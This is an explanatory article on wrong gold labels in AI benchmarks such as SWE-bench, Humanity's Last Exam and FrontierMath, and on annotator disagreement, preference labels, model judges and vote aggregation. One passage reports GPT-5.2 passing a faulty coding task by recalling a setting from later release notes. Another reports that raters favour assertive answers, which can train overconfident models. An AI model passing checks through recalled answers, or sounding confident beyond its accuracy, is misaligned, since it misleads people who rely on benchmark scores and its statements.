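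As with FrontierMath, the corrections raised every score without changing the models' ranking. They also made the models look less overconfident. On the repaired questions, a measure of the gap between GPT-5.2's stated confidence and its actual accuracy fell from 63 to 28, apparently because many of its confident answers had been correct but marked wrong.

The gains may be somewhat overstated, because the team used models' answers as evidence when deciding what to repair. Where the experts were unsure, this could have moved the gold labels towards the models' usual answers. Some of the researchers are on Alibaba's Qwen team, but Qwen3-Max gained no more than most of its competitors.

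The type of fault depended on the subject. Among the mathematics and biology questions that failed the first check, over 92% were properly stated, but the gold label was wrong for 37% in mathematics and 38% in biology. In physics, engineering and the humanities, the reviewers could not determine about two-thirds to three-quarters of the answers.

Some of the corrections depended on what the question writer meant to ask. One question was about a technique in which a small language model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each word. It asked how often words would be accepted if the same model did both jobs. The gold label was "less than 1", because small numerical differences in the hardware can lead to occasional rejections. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is correct in theory. The original label can be correct on real machines, but the question didn't make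 clear that it was about them.

### SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-bench Verified is a subset of SWE-bench, which pairs bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects with the fixes that programmers eventually made. The model receives the report and the unfixed code, but not the automated tests that check its fix. These tests serve as the gold label, although programmers originally wrote them to check one particular fix.

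OpenAI knew that many of the tests were unfair. For *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), it recruited 93 developers experienced in Python, who had to pass an entry test based on 50 tasks that its engineers had labelled. Three developers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks. They rated from 0 to 3 how underspecified the description was and how likely the tests were to reject a valid repair. OpenAI removed a task if any one of the three gave it 2 or more on either question.

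This rule removed 68.3% of the tasks and left about 540, from which OpenAI chose 500. GPT-4o's best score was 33.2% on the new set, compared with 16% on the original. OpenAI expected the rule to remove some good tasks, and accepted that to be more confident in the rest.

It later returned to the tasks that models kept failing. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%):

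- In 49 tasks, the tests insisted on details that a correct repair didn't need. For one task they required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that didn't appear in the description.
- In 26, the tests covered work that the description didn't mention. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a repair that had fixed three.
- The other 7 had various faults.

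These 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If 59.4% of the whole benchmark were faulty, 297 tasks would have serious faults, including 215 of the 362 that nobody audited. This is unlikely, because o3 solved those 362 consistently, so at least some repairs pass their tests.

The 16.4% is still a minimum, because tests can also be too lenient. A task with lenient tests is easy to pass, so an audit of failures will rarely include it.

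A model can also pass a faulty task for the wrong reason. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the description did not specify. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from the release notes of a later version of the software.

OpenAI therefore recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer set of tasks taken from software projects in a similar way. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of this benchmark that OpenAI carried out soon afterwards. A program examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts for all 731 public tasks, and flagged 286 as possibly broken. Two separate reviews of the flagged tasks followed. In one, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken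 tasks, or 27.4% of the public tasks. In the other, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

Some of the faults were tiny. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions specified one space where the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions failed.

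The engineers formed their own view before seeing the program's analysis, which limits its influence on them. But they knew they were reviewing suspect tasks, and may have been more likely to call them broken. On the other hand, neither review covered the 445 tasks that the program passed, so the estimate leaves out any faults in those.

The engineers also reported lenient tests as the main problem more often than the agents did, in 9.4% of the benchmark compared with 4.1%. Leniency stands out even more in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a blog post published the day after OpenAI's recommendation. The post audited 100 randomly chosen tasks, with analysis by Claude, and found that many tests hardly checked the required behaviour. One task was to let users register without an email address, but both of its tests supplied one. Another task had the opposite fault. The original programmers had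 mistakenly made the operator "is not one of" behave exactly like "is one of", and the tests required the same behaviour.

The estimate relies heavily on one model's judgement. But a random sample includes tasks that models pass, so it can reveal lenient tests that an audit of failures would miss.

### Why difficult questions are more often wrong

As with ImageNet, keeping only the questions that models fail raises the share of wrong gold labels. A simple calculation shows by how much. Suppose that 5% of the questions submitted for an exam have a wrong gold label, and the organisers keep only those that a model gets "wrong". The model will rarely give the same wrong answer as the writer, so nearly all of the mislabelled questions survive. Many of the sound ones don't. If *e* is the share of submitted questions with wrong labels, and *a* is the model's accuracy on sound questions, the share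 of wrong labels among the questions kept is:

e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − a))

This assumes that the model never matches a wrong label. With *e* at 5%, the result depends heavily on how good the model is:

| Model's accuracy on sound questions | Wrong labels among the questions kept |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 80% | 21% |
| 90% | 34% |
| 95% | 51% |

Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted questions are mislabelled and the model answers 80% of the sound ones correctly. The filter keeps all 50 mislabelled questions but only 190 of the 950 sound ones, so 21% of the 240 questions kept are mislabelled. A better model raises this share by removing more of the sound questions, even if the writers are as careful as before. An exam that relies on this filter therefore needs more careful checking as models improve.

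Humanity's Last Exam selected questions that language models got wrong. The SWE-bench Verified audit applied a similar filter to a finished benchmark, so its 59.4% faulty share covers only tasks that o3 struggled with. Such filters also favor trick questions, like the one about oganesson, which a model that follows the standard sources will get wrong.

Thorough checking would remove many of these questions, but it can take nearly as long as answering them. At one working day per problem, solving all 350 original FrontierMath problems again would take mathematicians 350 working days. Their time is expensive, and each problem needs someone who knows that branch of mathematics. Reading the writer's solution is quicker, but the reviewer can easily accept the writer's mistake. For software tasks, the reviewer has to imagine all the valid repairs that other programmers might write, and the three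 developers who passed each task in SWE-bench Verified evidently didn't think of enough of them. Auditors have also found many errors in BIRD and Spider 2.0, which test whether models can write database queries.

When models were weak, their answers did little to help find errors. In 2024, none of the six models tested on FrontierMath solved more than 2% of the problems, so a model's failure was almost no evidence that the gold label was wrong. Once models could solve many of the problems, an answer that differed from the gold label became a reason to recheck the question. AI also makes it much cheaper to review every question in detail. The three 2026 audits that covered a whole benchmark (FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro) all used models to find suspect questions and people to make or check the final decisions.

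OpenAI blames many of the faults in its two coding benchmarks on reusing material that programmers wrote for other purposes, and wants experienced developers to write new tests for evaluating models. That should reduce mismatches between descriptions and tests, but 42% of FrontierMath's problems had errors even though they were written to evaluate models.

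## Disagreement and preference labels where no single answer is right

An audit of ImageNet or FrontierMath can count errors because most items have one correct answer. When people judge whether a comment is toxic, or which of two chatbot replies is better, more than one answer may be defensible. Keeping only the majority label then discards valid answers along with mistakes.

### Disagreement as information

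Aroyo and Welty argued in 2015 that the different labels people give an item can reflect a range of reasonable interpretations. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018) describes CrowdTruth, the method associated with this view. It scores items, labels and workers separately, so disagreement can be attributed to an unclear sentence or a poorly defined category as well as to a worker.

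In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) proposed the term "human label variation" because she thinks "disagreement" implies that the different views can't all be right. She accepts that annotators also make mistakes, and that a majority vote makes sense for questions such as whether an image contains a bird. For other questions, she wants dataset makers to publish every annotator's labels, and researchers to test models against the whole spread of answers.

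When an item has only a few labels, the most popular one can change as more people label it. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, built a dataset called ChaosNLI for natural language inference, in which an annotator reads a context and a statement and decides whether the statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. They collected 100 new labels for each of 3,113 pairs from two standard datasets, SNLI and MNLI, choosing pairs on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed. The most popular label changed for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs. These changed pairs make up about 4% and 5% of the full sets they came from.

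One context describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the statement is that she is listening to music. Three of the five original annotators called this definitely correct, but 93 of the 100 new ones chose "neither", which settled the case. In another pair, a person is gliding with a huge parachute. The extra labels did not settle whether the person is "falling to safety", because the new annotators split 50 to 50.

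Carelessness probably doesn't explain most of these splits. About 40% of the crowd workers failed the entry test for these pairs, and one in ten of the later items was a control question. Nie and colleagues asked a separate group of 100 people to label samples of 200 pairs. The new group's majority label matched the first group's on 94% of the SNLI pairs and 86% of the MNLI pairs, and the two groups divided in similar proportions. But a repeatable split doesn't prove that both answers are defensible, because if 30% of people misread a sentence, about 30% of the next hundred will probably misread it too.

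On social questions, disagreement can depend on who the annotators are. For *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), 123 people in the United States rated the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 ratings per conversation. A rating counted as "unsafe" if the person answered yes to any of 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations.

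In-house safety experts labelled the same conversations, and the crowd's majority disagreed with them on 34%. The experts said "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" for 30% of the conversations, and the reverse was true for 4%. An audit that took the experts' labels as correct would count the majority vote of 104 people as wrong about a third of the time. The experts also write the guidelines for safety ratings, so they may have been applying company policy while the crowd gave its own opinion.

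In one conversation, a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replies, "Great! I will be here when you return!" *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports that 70% of the 23 Black raters called the conversation unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. A majority vote of the White raters alone would not have flagged it.

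They chose that conversation as an illustration, and it isn't typical. Across 1,340 conversations, including some with raters in India, neither race nor gender had a clear effect on its own, but combinations of the two did. Homan and colleagues estimate that East Asian women were about half as likely as White men to rate a conversation unsafe. Age also mattered, although the paper's text and one of its figure captions give opposite directions for the effect. A team that balanced its annotators by race alone could still get different labels if the mix of men and women changed.

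### Separating mistakes from defensible answers

Some disagreement is plain error, and a dataset that keeps every label keeps the errors as well. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate sincere differences of belief from rater error or poor task design. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, tried to do this for 500 of the ChaosNLI pairs by examining annotators' reasons:

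1. Four annotators, most of them master's students in computational linguistics, chose one or more labels for each pair and wrote a sentence explaining each choice.
2. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the explanations for each pair, without names, and judged whether each one made sense for its label. Their own explanations were among them.

A label counts as an error if nobody who chose it accepted their own explanation when they reviewed it later. One item pairs a context, in which a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents", with the statement that they can cost as much as $5. Two of the four annotators chose "neither" because the context gives no maximum, and all four accepted this explanation. The third called the statement correct, but all four rejected the explanation, including its writer, so that label counts as an error. The fourth called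 the statement incorrect because the context gives a price of 5 or 6 cents. That label also counts as an error because its writer later rejected the explanation, although two of the others accepted it.

The last label is an error by its author's own verdict, but it would survive a vote of the other three. This choice of judge makes a large difference to the results:

| | Different labels | Labels per pair |
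|---|---|---|
| All labels from the first round | 878 | 1.76 |
| Kept if an author stood by the explanation | 749 | 1.50 |
| Kept if at least two of the other three accepted it | 642 | 1.28 |

One label per pair would make 500 labels, so the first round produced 378 extra ones. Assuming that no pair lost all its labels, error accounts for about a third of the extra labels when annotators judged their own labels, and about three-fifths when their colleagues judged them. These pairs came from a set chosen for low agreement, so the proportions may not hold for ordinary data.

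The method can both keep errors and discard valid labels. An annotator who misunderstands the task may accept the same bad explanation twice, and one who reads three colleagues' reasons for another label may abandon a defensible view. Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after annotators checked their own explanations, and to 0.69 after their colleagues checked them. But removing labels that colleagues reject tends to raise agreement whether or not the labels were wrong.

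Later analyses of the same data examine whether the remaining disagreement comes from difficult items or from lasting differences between people. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) reports that the four annotators used the labels in different proportions and were not interchangeable. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) split the variation in the second-round judgements among four sources. The person judging accounted for the most variance (1.16), followed by the item (0.94), the particular pairing of judge and author (0.23) and the author (0.02).

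Chew and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that stable differences between annotators explain the disagreement better than difficult items do. By their own criterion, the parts for the author and the pairing should be much larger than the part for the item, but they are much smaller. The part for the judge is large, but that may just be because some of the four judges were stricter than others. Four people are also too few to say much about annotators in general.

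The two rounds of annotation took about 164 hours for 500 pairs, which is a good reason to try models. Weber-Genzel and colleagues asked GPT-4 how well each human explanation supported its label. Of the 100 labels it rated most doubtful, 46 were errors. There were 47 errors in the top 100 when labels were ranked by the other annotators' judgements, and a random 100 would contain about 15. Over the whole list, the ranking based on the other annotators' judgements was clearly better than GPT-4's.

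Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025), in *EVADE*, replaced people in both rounds with open-weight Llama and Qwen models. The models wrote explanations for nearly every possible label of every pair, including many labels that no annotator had chosen. The models then scored the explanations, and the best setup found 31 errors in its top 100. The comparison with GPT-4 is uneven because GPT-4 worked from explanations written by people, but a model's ability to argue for a label appears to be weak evidence that the label is defensible.

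Zuo and colleagues also used the models' verdicts to remove labels from the human data, and trained two small language models on the rest. This improved the F1 score in all 24 combinations they tried, but in 23 of them it also moved the predicted probabilities further from the answers of ChaosNLI's 100 annotators. Removing the labels that people had taken back gave worse results on both measures in nearly every case. The greater distance from the ChaosNLI answers doesn't show that the removed labels were right, because the 100 annotators made mistakes too, and a dataset without errors should differ somewhat from their answers.

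### How often people agree about which reply is better

Preference labels raise the same problem on a larger scale, because AI developers use them to train chatbots. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors ranked between four and nine replies to each prompt. The researchers then trained a reward model, which gives every reply a score *r*, to predict the contractors' choices:

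P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Finally, they trained the chatbot to produce replies with high scores. Each reply gets a single score, which has to represent everyone's preferences. If 60% of labellers prefer reply A and 40% prefer B, the reward model can record this as a difference of about 0.4 between the scores. But training the chatbot to raise its score pushes it towards A, even when it is talking to someone who would prefer B.

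The contractors who supplied InstructGPT's training labels agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, which supplied no training labels, agreed 77.3% of the time, although its members hadn't taken the same screening test. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the company's crowd workers only about 63% of the time. Anthropic had chosen its best workers by the quality of their conversations with the model and had not filtered them by agreement.

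Agreement also depends on the question. For *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowd workers agreed more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately than when they gave one overall preference. An overall preference requires weighing the two, and people can weigh them differently. In *HREF* (2024), which used carefully screened graduates, agreement ranged from about 60% to 74% across types of task. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports a higher figure, 81%, but leaves out ties.

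| Data | Who is compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | training labellers with each other | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT | held-out labellers with each other | 77.3% |
| Earlier OpenAI work on summaries | researchers with each other | 73% |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | researchers with crowd workers | about 63% |
| Safe RLHF, overall preference | crowd workers with each other | 61.7% |
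| Safe RLHF, helpfulness only | crowd workers with each other | 69.0% |
| Safe RLHF, safety only | crowd workers with each other | 66.5% |
| HREF | each crowd worker with the others | about 60–74% |
| MT-Bench, without ties | people with each other | 81% |
| MT-Bench, without ties | GPT-4 with people | 85% |

With two options, random choices would agree 50% of the time, so 63% is not much better than chance. It corresponds to a kappa of about 0.26 if both replies win equally often. The rows aren't a ranking of the annotators, because the studies used different replies and agreement is easier when one reply is good and the other is terrible.

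These percentages can't show how much of the disagreement is error. Suppose that every pair has a better reply and each annotator independently picks it three-quarters of the time. Two annotators will agree on 0.75² + 0.25², or about 63%, of the pairs. Now suppose that nobody makes mistakes, but every pair divides people 75 to 25 as a matter of taste. Agreement is again about 63%. A majority vote usually identifies the better reply in the first case, but in the second it discards the preference of a quarter of people on every pair.

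Annotators can also agree for a bad reason. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking and colleagues had models write answers that varied in assertiveness, then asked annotators to look for errors and rate the answers overall. Confident wording distorted the annotators' judgements of errors, so they could miss false statements. They also preferred the more assertive answers, and gave too little weight to factual mistakes and inconsistency in their overall ratings.

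Missing a false statement because it is well written is an error, unlike human label variation, where annotators disagree but each label is defensible. Preference labels therefore reflect both annotators' tastes and their failures to notice mistakes. Hosking and colleagues found preliminary evidence that training on such labels makes models sound more assertive.

### Models as judges

MT-Bench gave developers a reason to use models in place of human raters. GPT-4 agreed with people on 85% of the comparisons without ties, slightly more often than people agreed with each other. It agreed with them about 70% of the time when the two chatbots were of similar quality, and almost always when one was far better. The overall figure would therefore have been higher if more of the comparisons had been between chatbots of very different quality.

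Other work in 2023 used models' preferences for training. In *RLAIF*, Lee and colleagues at Google trained models to summarise text, using preference labels from a language model. People preferred the resulting summaries to the starting model's about as often as when the labels came from people. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois and colleagues simulated annotators using several models with different prompts. They also reversed some of the labels at random, because the models' labels varied less than people's.

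These experiments show that model preferences can produce a chatbot that people like on average, but not whether the people who disagree with the majority like it too. Randomly reversing labels restores the amount of disagreement but not its pattern. In DICES, for example, disagreement was concentrated in certain conversations and groups of raters, and random reversals would spread it across all of them.

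*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) compared o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, with 468 crowd workers who assessed 900 chatbot replies, about five people to a reply. The alpha between o3 and the average human score was 0.583, while the alpha between each person and the average of the others was only 0.320. Both are below 0.667, the minimum for even tentative conclusions under Krippendorff's rule. When the researchers looked at cases where o3 and the crowd workers differed, they tended to side with o3, and they suggest that the workers may have lacked knowledge or time.

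He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, tested whether a model could replace one annotator without changing how much the group agrees. They replaced each annotator in turn with the model, recalculated agreement (alpha) many times on random samples of the items, and checked whether the difference stayed within a fixed margin. They established equivalence for film ratings (p = 0.004) but not for political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact (p = 0.155). The PolitiFact result leaves open whether the model changes agreement by more than the margin.

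Passing the test is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the test only compares levels of agreement. A replacement annotator can match the old level without sharing the views of the person who left. For example, if the people in a group hardly agree, replacing one of them with a random number generator would barely change alpha.

### Why matching human agreement is not enough

A model that agrees with people as often as they agree with each other cannot necessarily replace them, as a small example shows. Suppose ten people judge 100 chatbot replies as acceptable or harmful. All ten agree on 60 replies. On the other 40, the seven people in group A say "acceptable" and the three in group B say "harmful". A model always gives the majority's answer.

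| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Two different people, averaged over all pairs | 81% |
| The model with one person, averaged over all ten | 88% |
| The model with the majority label | 100% |
| The model with members of group A | 100% |
| The model with members of group B | 60% |

The first figure comes from the 45 possible pairs of people. In 24 of them, both people belong to the same group, so agreement on the disputed replies is 24/45, or 53%. Agreement over all 100 replies is therefore (60 + 40 × 0.53) / 100, or 81%. The model scores well above this and matches the majority label on every reply, but its labels include none of group B's objections to the 40 disputed replies.

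This is not a quirk of the numbers. If a share *p* of a large population gives the majority answer to a yes-or-no question, two random people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², and a model that gives the majority answer agrees with a random person with probability *p*. The model's advantage is

p − [p² + (1 − p)²] = (1 − p)(2p − 1)

which can't be negative when *p* is at least one half. The advantage is greatest, at 12.5 percentage points, when people divide 75 to 25. GPT-4's lead of four points on MT-Bench is therefore compatible with a judge that mostly predicts the majority. So is o3's higher alpha, because a model that predicts the average score will usually be closer to it than an individual is.

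Whether this matters depends on why the groups disagree, which the agreement figures don't show. If group B misread the 40 replies, the model's labels would be better than a typical person's, and replacing people with the model would raise accuracy. If group B noticed a real harm that group A doesn't experience, replacing people would hide that harm.

A majority vote of the ten people would also erase group B's view. But a researcher who kept all ten sets of labels could go back and find the 40 disputed replies, whereas the model gives each reply a single label that doesn't show whether people would disagree with it.

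Models can produce more than one answer, and there is some evidence that this helps to match the spread of people's answers. Zuo and colleagues trained one copy of a small model on sets of labels that Llama 3.3 70B had generated and checked, and another copy on the labels of the four human annotators. They then compared each copy's predictions with the answers of 100 people on other ChaosNLI pairs. The copy trained on Llama's labels scored 0.07 and the copy trained on human labels scored 0.17, where 0 is a perfect match.

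Much of that gain came from spreading weight across the labels. Before the checking step, Llama had justified all three labels for every pair, so training on its output gave each label equal weight. That alone scored 0.12, better than the human labels, because people disagree about so many of these pairs. The further improvement to 0.07 suggests that the model could also partly predict which answers people would give. But a predicted split of 70 to 30 doesn't show which people are in the minority. To check whether a model misses a particular group's objections, researchers would have to compare its predictions with that group's own labels, as the DICES data allow.

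## How repeated labelling and quality checks reduce error

When an item has one correct answer, dataset makers often ask several people to label it and keep the most common label. How much this helps depends on how accurate the annotators are and whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

### What a majority vote gains

Suppose that three annotators each choose between two labels and are right with probability *p*, and that their errors are independent, so one person's mistake on an item doesn't make another's any more likely. The majority is right if all three are right, which has probability *p*³, or if exactly two are, which can happen in three ways, each with probability *p*²(1 − *p*). If *p* is 0.8, the majority is right with probability 0.512 + 0.384, or 89.6%.

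For any odd number *k* of annotators, the probability that the majority is right is

Σ C(k, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from (k + 1)/2 to k

Here C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose which *i* annotators are right. With five annotators who are each right with probability 0.8, the terms for five, four and three correct votes are 0.3277, 0.4096 and 0.2048, which add up to a 94.2% chance that the majority is right.

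| Accuracy of each annotator | Three votes | Five votes | Seven votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% | 99.7% |
| 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% | 96.7% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 71.0% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 29.0% |

When annotators choosing between two labels are right less than half the time, adding votes makes the majority label less accurate. This can happen even with good annotators, because someone who is right 80% of the time overall may usually be wrong on the hardest items, such as photographs of two similar snakes. Voting then corrects occasional mistakes on the easy items but makes wrong labels on the hard ones look more certain. With more than two labels, the correct one can win with less than half of the votes if the wrong votes are spread over several labels.

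Shared errors limit how much voting can improve accuracy. Suppose each annotator labels 80% of items correctly, but they all misread the same instruction and so get the same 10% of items wrong. If their other errors are independent, each annotator is right on about 89% of the remaining items. A majority vote of five then gives the correct label for 89.0% of all items, compared with 94.2% if all their errors were independent. Adding more votes cannot raise accuracy above 90%.

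### Weighting annotators when nobody knows the truth

A majority vote gives a careless worker as much influence as a careful one. Dawid and Skene (1979) showed in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* how to estimate each annotator's error rates without knowing the true labels. They developed the method for patient records, where doctors may record the same patient's history differently.

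Their model has a confusion matrix for each annotator. This is a table of how likely the annotator is to give each label, for every possible true label. The matrices, the true labels and how common each label is are all unknown at first, and the method estimates them by alternating between two calculations:

1. Start with a rough guess at the true labels, such as the share of votes that each label received.
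2. Treat the guess as correct and fill in the confusion matrices. If an annotator called 15 of 20 supposedly abusive comments abusive, the entry is 0.75. A comment that is 70% likely to be abusive counts as 0.7 of an abusive comment. The same counts show how common each label is.
3. Use the matrices to recalculate how probable each label is for each item. For each possible label, multiply how common it is by the probability that each annotator would have voted as they did if it were the true one. Then scale the results to add up to 1.
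4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example in which the method overrules the majority. In terms of comments, suppose that 20% are abusive and that three annotators vote on one of them:

| Annotator | Says "abusive" when it is | Says "abusive" when it isn't | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.40 | abusive |
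| B | 0.65 | 0.30 | abusive |
| C | 0.90 | 0.20 | acceptable |

- **Abusive:** 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975
- **Acceptable:** 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

The probability that the comment is acceptable is 0.0768 / (0.0768 + 0.00975), or 89%, although two of the three annotators called it abusive. This is partly because abusive comments are rare. But even if half of all comments were abusive, the probability would still be 66%, because C rarely misses an abusive comment and the other two often call acceptable comments abusive.

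The matrices also let the model use labels from annotators who are reliably wrong. On a yes-or-no question, someone who always gives the wrong answer is as informative as someone who is always right. An annotator who answers "abusive" 90% of the time, regardless of the comment, has no effect on the result.

*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* reports a 2026 simulation with twelve annotators, two of them adversarial. With five labels per item, a majority vote recovered 87.3% of the true labels and Dawid and Skene's method recovered 94.4%. When mediocre annotators replaced the adversarial ones, the majority vote improved to 91.1%, while Dawid and Skene's method barely changed, at 94.6%.

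Real annotators may not fit the model, which assumes that their errors are independent once the true label is fixed. It also estimates each annotator's accuracy largely from how well they agree with the others. If everyone misreads an instruction in the same way, the model rates them all as accurate and gives the wrong labels a probability close to 1. If most annotators are adversarial, it can't separate correct labels from deliberately wrong ones. The basic version also can't distinguish a careless annotator from one who happened to get difficult items. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) adds that it is hard to guarantee how good a solution the alternating steps will reach.

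Passonneau and Carpenter applied the model to 45 words, with about 1,000 sentences per word. Up to 25 crowd workers chose the word's dictionary sense in each sentence. For 42 of the words, the model put at least 99% probability on its chosen label in about 80% or more of the sentences. Yet agreement among trained students, measured by alpha, was below 0.5 for 20 of the 45 words. The model is nearly certain because it treats the workers' votes as independent evidence, so it could be badly overconfident about sentences that confuse most people.

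It also can't detect when two labels overlap. For 19% of the sentences with the verb "meet", the students chose the sense "meet a need" while most workers chose "satisfy a condition". The next version of the dictionary dropped the sense the workers chose.

### How many crowd workers match an expert

In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) did much to establish the idea that several cheap labels could replace an expensive one. They had ten Mechanical Turk workers rate each of 100 news headlines for six emotions on a scale from 0 to 100, and for how positive or negative it was overall. Six experts had already rated the same headlines. The researchers averaged the ratings of different numbers of workers and measured how closely each average correlated with the experts' ratings.

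On average, four workers matched one expert at labelling emotions. Two were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, but joy took seven and surprise took nine. For fear, even ten workers fell slightly short, with a correlation of 0.689 compared with the expert's 0.711.

Two workers could match an expert on anger without being very consistent, because one expert's ratings had a correlation of only 0.459 with the average of the other five. The study also compared the average of several workers with a single expert, although averaging would improve experts' ratings too.

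Some of the other tasks had clearer answers. When ten workers voted on whether one sentence follows from another, their vote matched the gold label 89.7% of the time, while experts had agreed with each other 91% to 96% of the time. For the meaning of the word "president" in 177 passages, the vote differed from the gold label only once. In that case, nine of the ten workers had voted against the gold label, which turned out to be wrong.

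### A Mechanical Turk pipeline against GPT-4

Early comparisons between language models and crowd workers often judged workers individually or skipped the usual quality checks. In *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4*, He, Huang and colleagues (2024) tried to make the comparison fairer to the crowd. In 2023, they had 415 workers label 3,177 sentence segments from 200 biomedical abstracts as background, purpose, method, finding or other. The papers were newer than GPT-4's training data. A biomedical expert who had helped to design the labelling scheme provided the gold labels.

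The workers used one of two interfaces, and 20 people labelled each segment in each. The advanced interface had a colour-coded overview and a time lock that prevented hasty submissions. After every batch of 50 abstracts, the researchers looked for poor workers and barred them from later batches. They then compared eight ways of combining the labels. The table gives the accuracy of four of them on the advanced interface:

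| Method | All workers | Without barred workers | Without barred workers, plus GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 44.2% | 49.0% | 58.3% |
| Dawid and Skene, full matrices | 55.5% | 63.7% | 78.2% |
| Dawid and Skene, one accuracy per worker | 51.7% | 81.5% | 87.5% |
| MACE, which estimates who is answering carelessly | 79.8% | 80.7% | 87.0% |

GPT-4 alone scored 83.6%, higher than any combination of human labels. Most individual workers scored only 20% to 30%, and random guessing among five labels would give 20%. A majority vote did better than these workers because the wrong votes were spread over several labels. But it let them outvote the careful workers, while the best methods identified the careful workers and gave them more weight. The simpler version of Dawid and Skene's model probably did better than the full one because it has fewer parameters to estimate from a fairly small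 dataset.

Adding GPT-4 as one more annotator gave the highest accuracy, 87.5%. With the best crowd-only method, workers identified 85% of the findings and GPT-4 identified 78%, but GPT-4 did better on most of the other labels. People can therefore improve a model's labels even when they are less accurate than the model overall.

However, the combination beat GPT-4 with only two of the eight methods, and only on the advanced interface. A team without gold labels would not have known which method to choose, and a majority vote would have reduced GPT-4's accuracy by about 25 points. A difference of a few points also depends on whose labels count as correct. A doctoral student who knew the task well agreed with the biomedical expert on 85.9% of the segments. He and colleagues examined 200 of GPT-4's supposed errors and judged that 41% were due to ambiguous text.

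### Tests, hidden questions and feedback

An entry test can exclude people who don't understand a task, but it can't ensure that those who pass will keep trying, as the relabelling of TACRED showed. Most workers in He and colleagues' study did little better than chance, even though they had to watch a video, read the instructions and label an abstract to qualify. They also needed at least 3,000 accepted tasks and an approval rate of 98% or more on Mechanical Turk.

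Checks during the work reduced error more. He et al. labelled 10 of the 50 abstracts in each batch themselves and used them as hidden test questions. They also looked at workers who rarely agreed with the majority or who overused the rare label "other". They barred 152 of the 415 workers. Discarding everything these workers submitted raised average accuracy across the eight methods from 54.6% to 63.1% on the advanced interface, and from 56.0% to 58.3% on the basic one. Discarding only the batch in which a worker was caught raised accuracy much less.

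A team can also use known answers to weight each worker's vote. If a worker is right with probability *a* on a yes-or-no question, the best weight is log(a / (1 − a)), assuming errors are independent and equally likely whichever answer is correct. One worker who is right 90% of the time then outweighs five who are right 60% of the time. The weight is zero for someone who guesses and negative for someone who is usually wrong. Snow and colleagues used a fuller version of this rule, with separate error rates for each answer, and raised accuracy by an average of 4.0 points on one task and 3.4 on another. They estimated the weights from 95% of the items at a time, so a team with only a few known answers might gain less.

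The interface may matter as much as the checks. The best result from human labels was 81.5% with the advanced interface and 67.5% with the basic one. The two interfaces differed in several ways, so the time lock may not explain the difference.

The evidence for giving workers feedback is weaker. Passonneau and Carpenter compared workers' labels with the current majority and warned those who did very badly. They blocked only 5 of 228 workers and later readmitted one. But they didn't compare the warned workers with similar ones who got no warning, and they also set a stricter entry requirement of 20,000 completed tasks. All of these checks were designed for careless people, and automated respondents can now pass some of them.

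### Language models as a crowd

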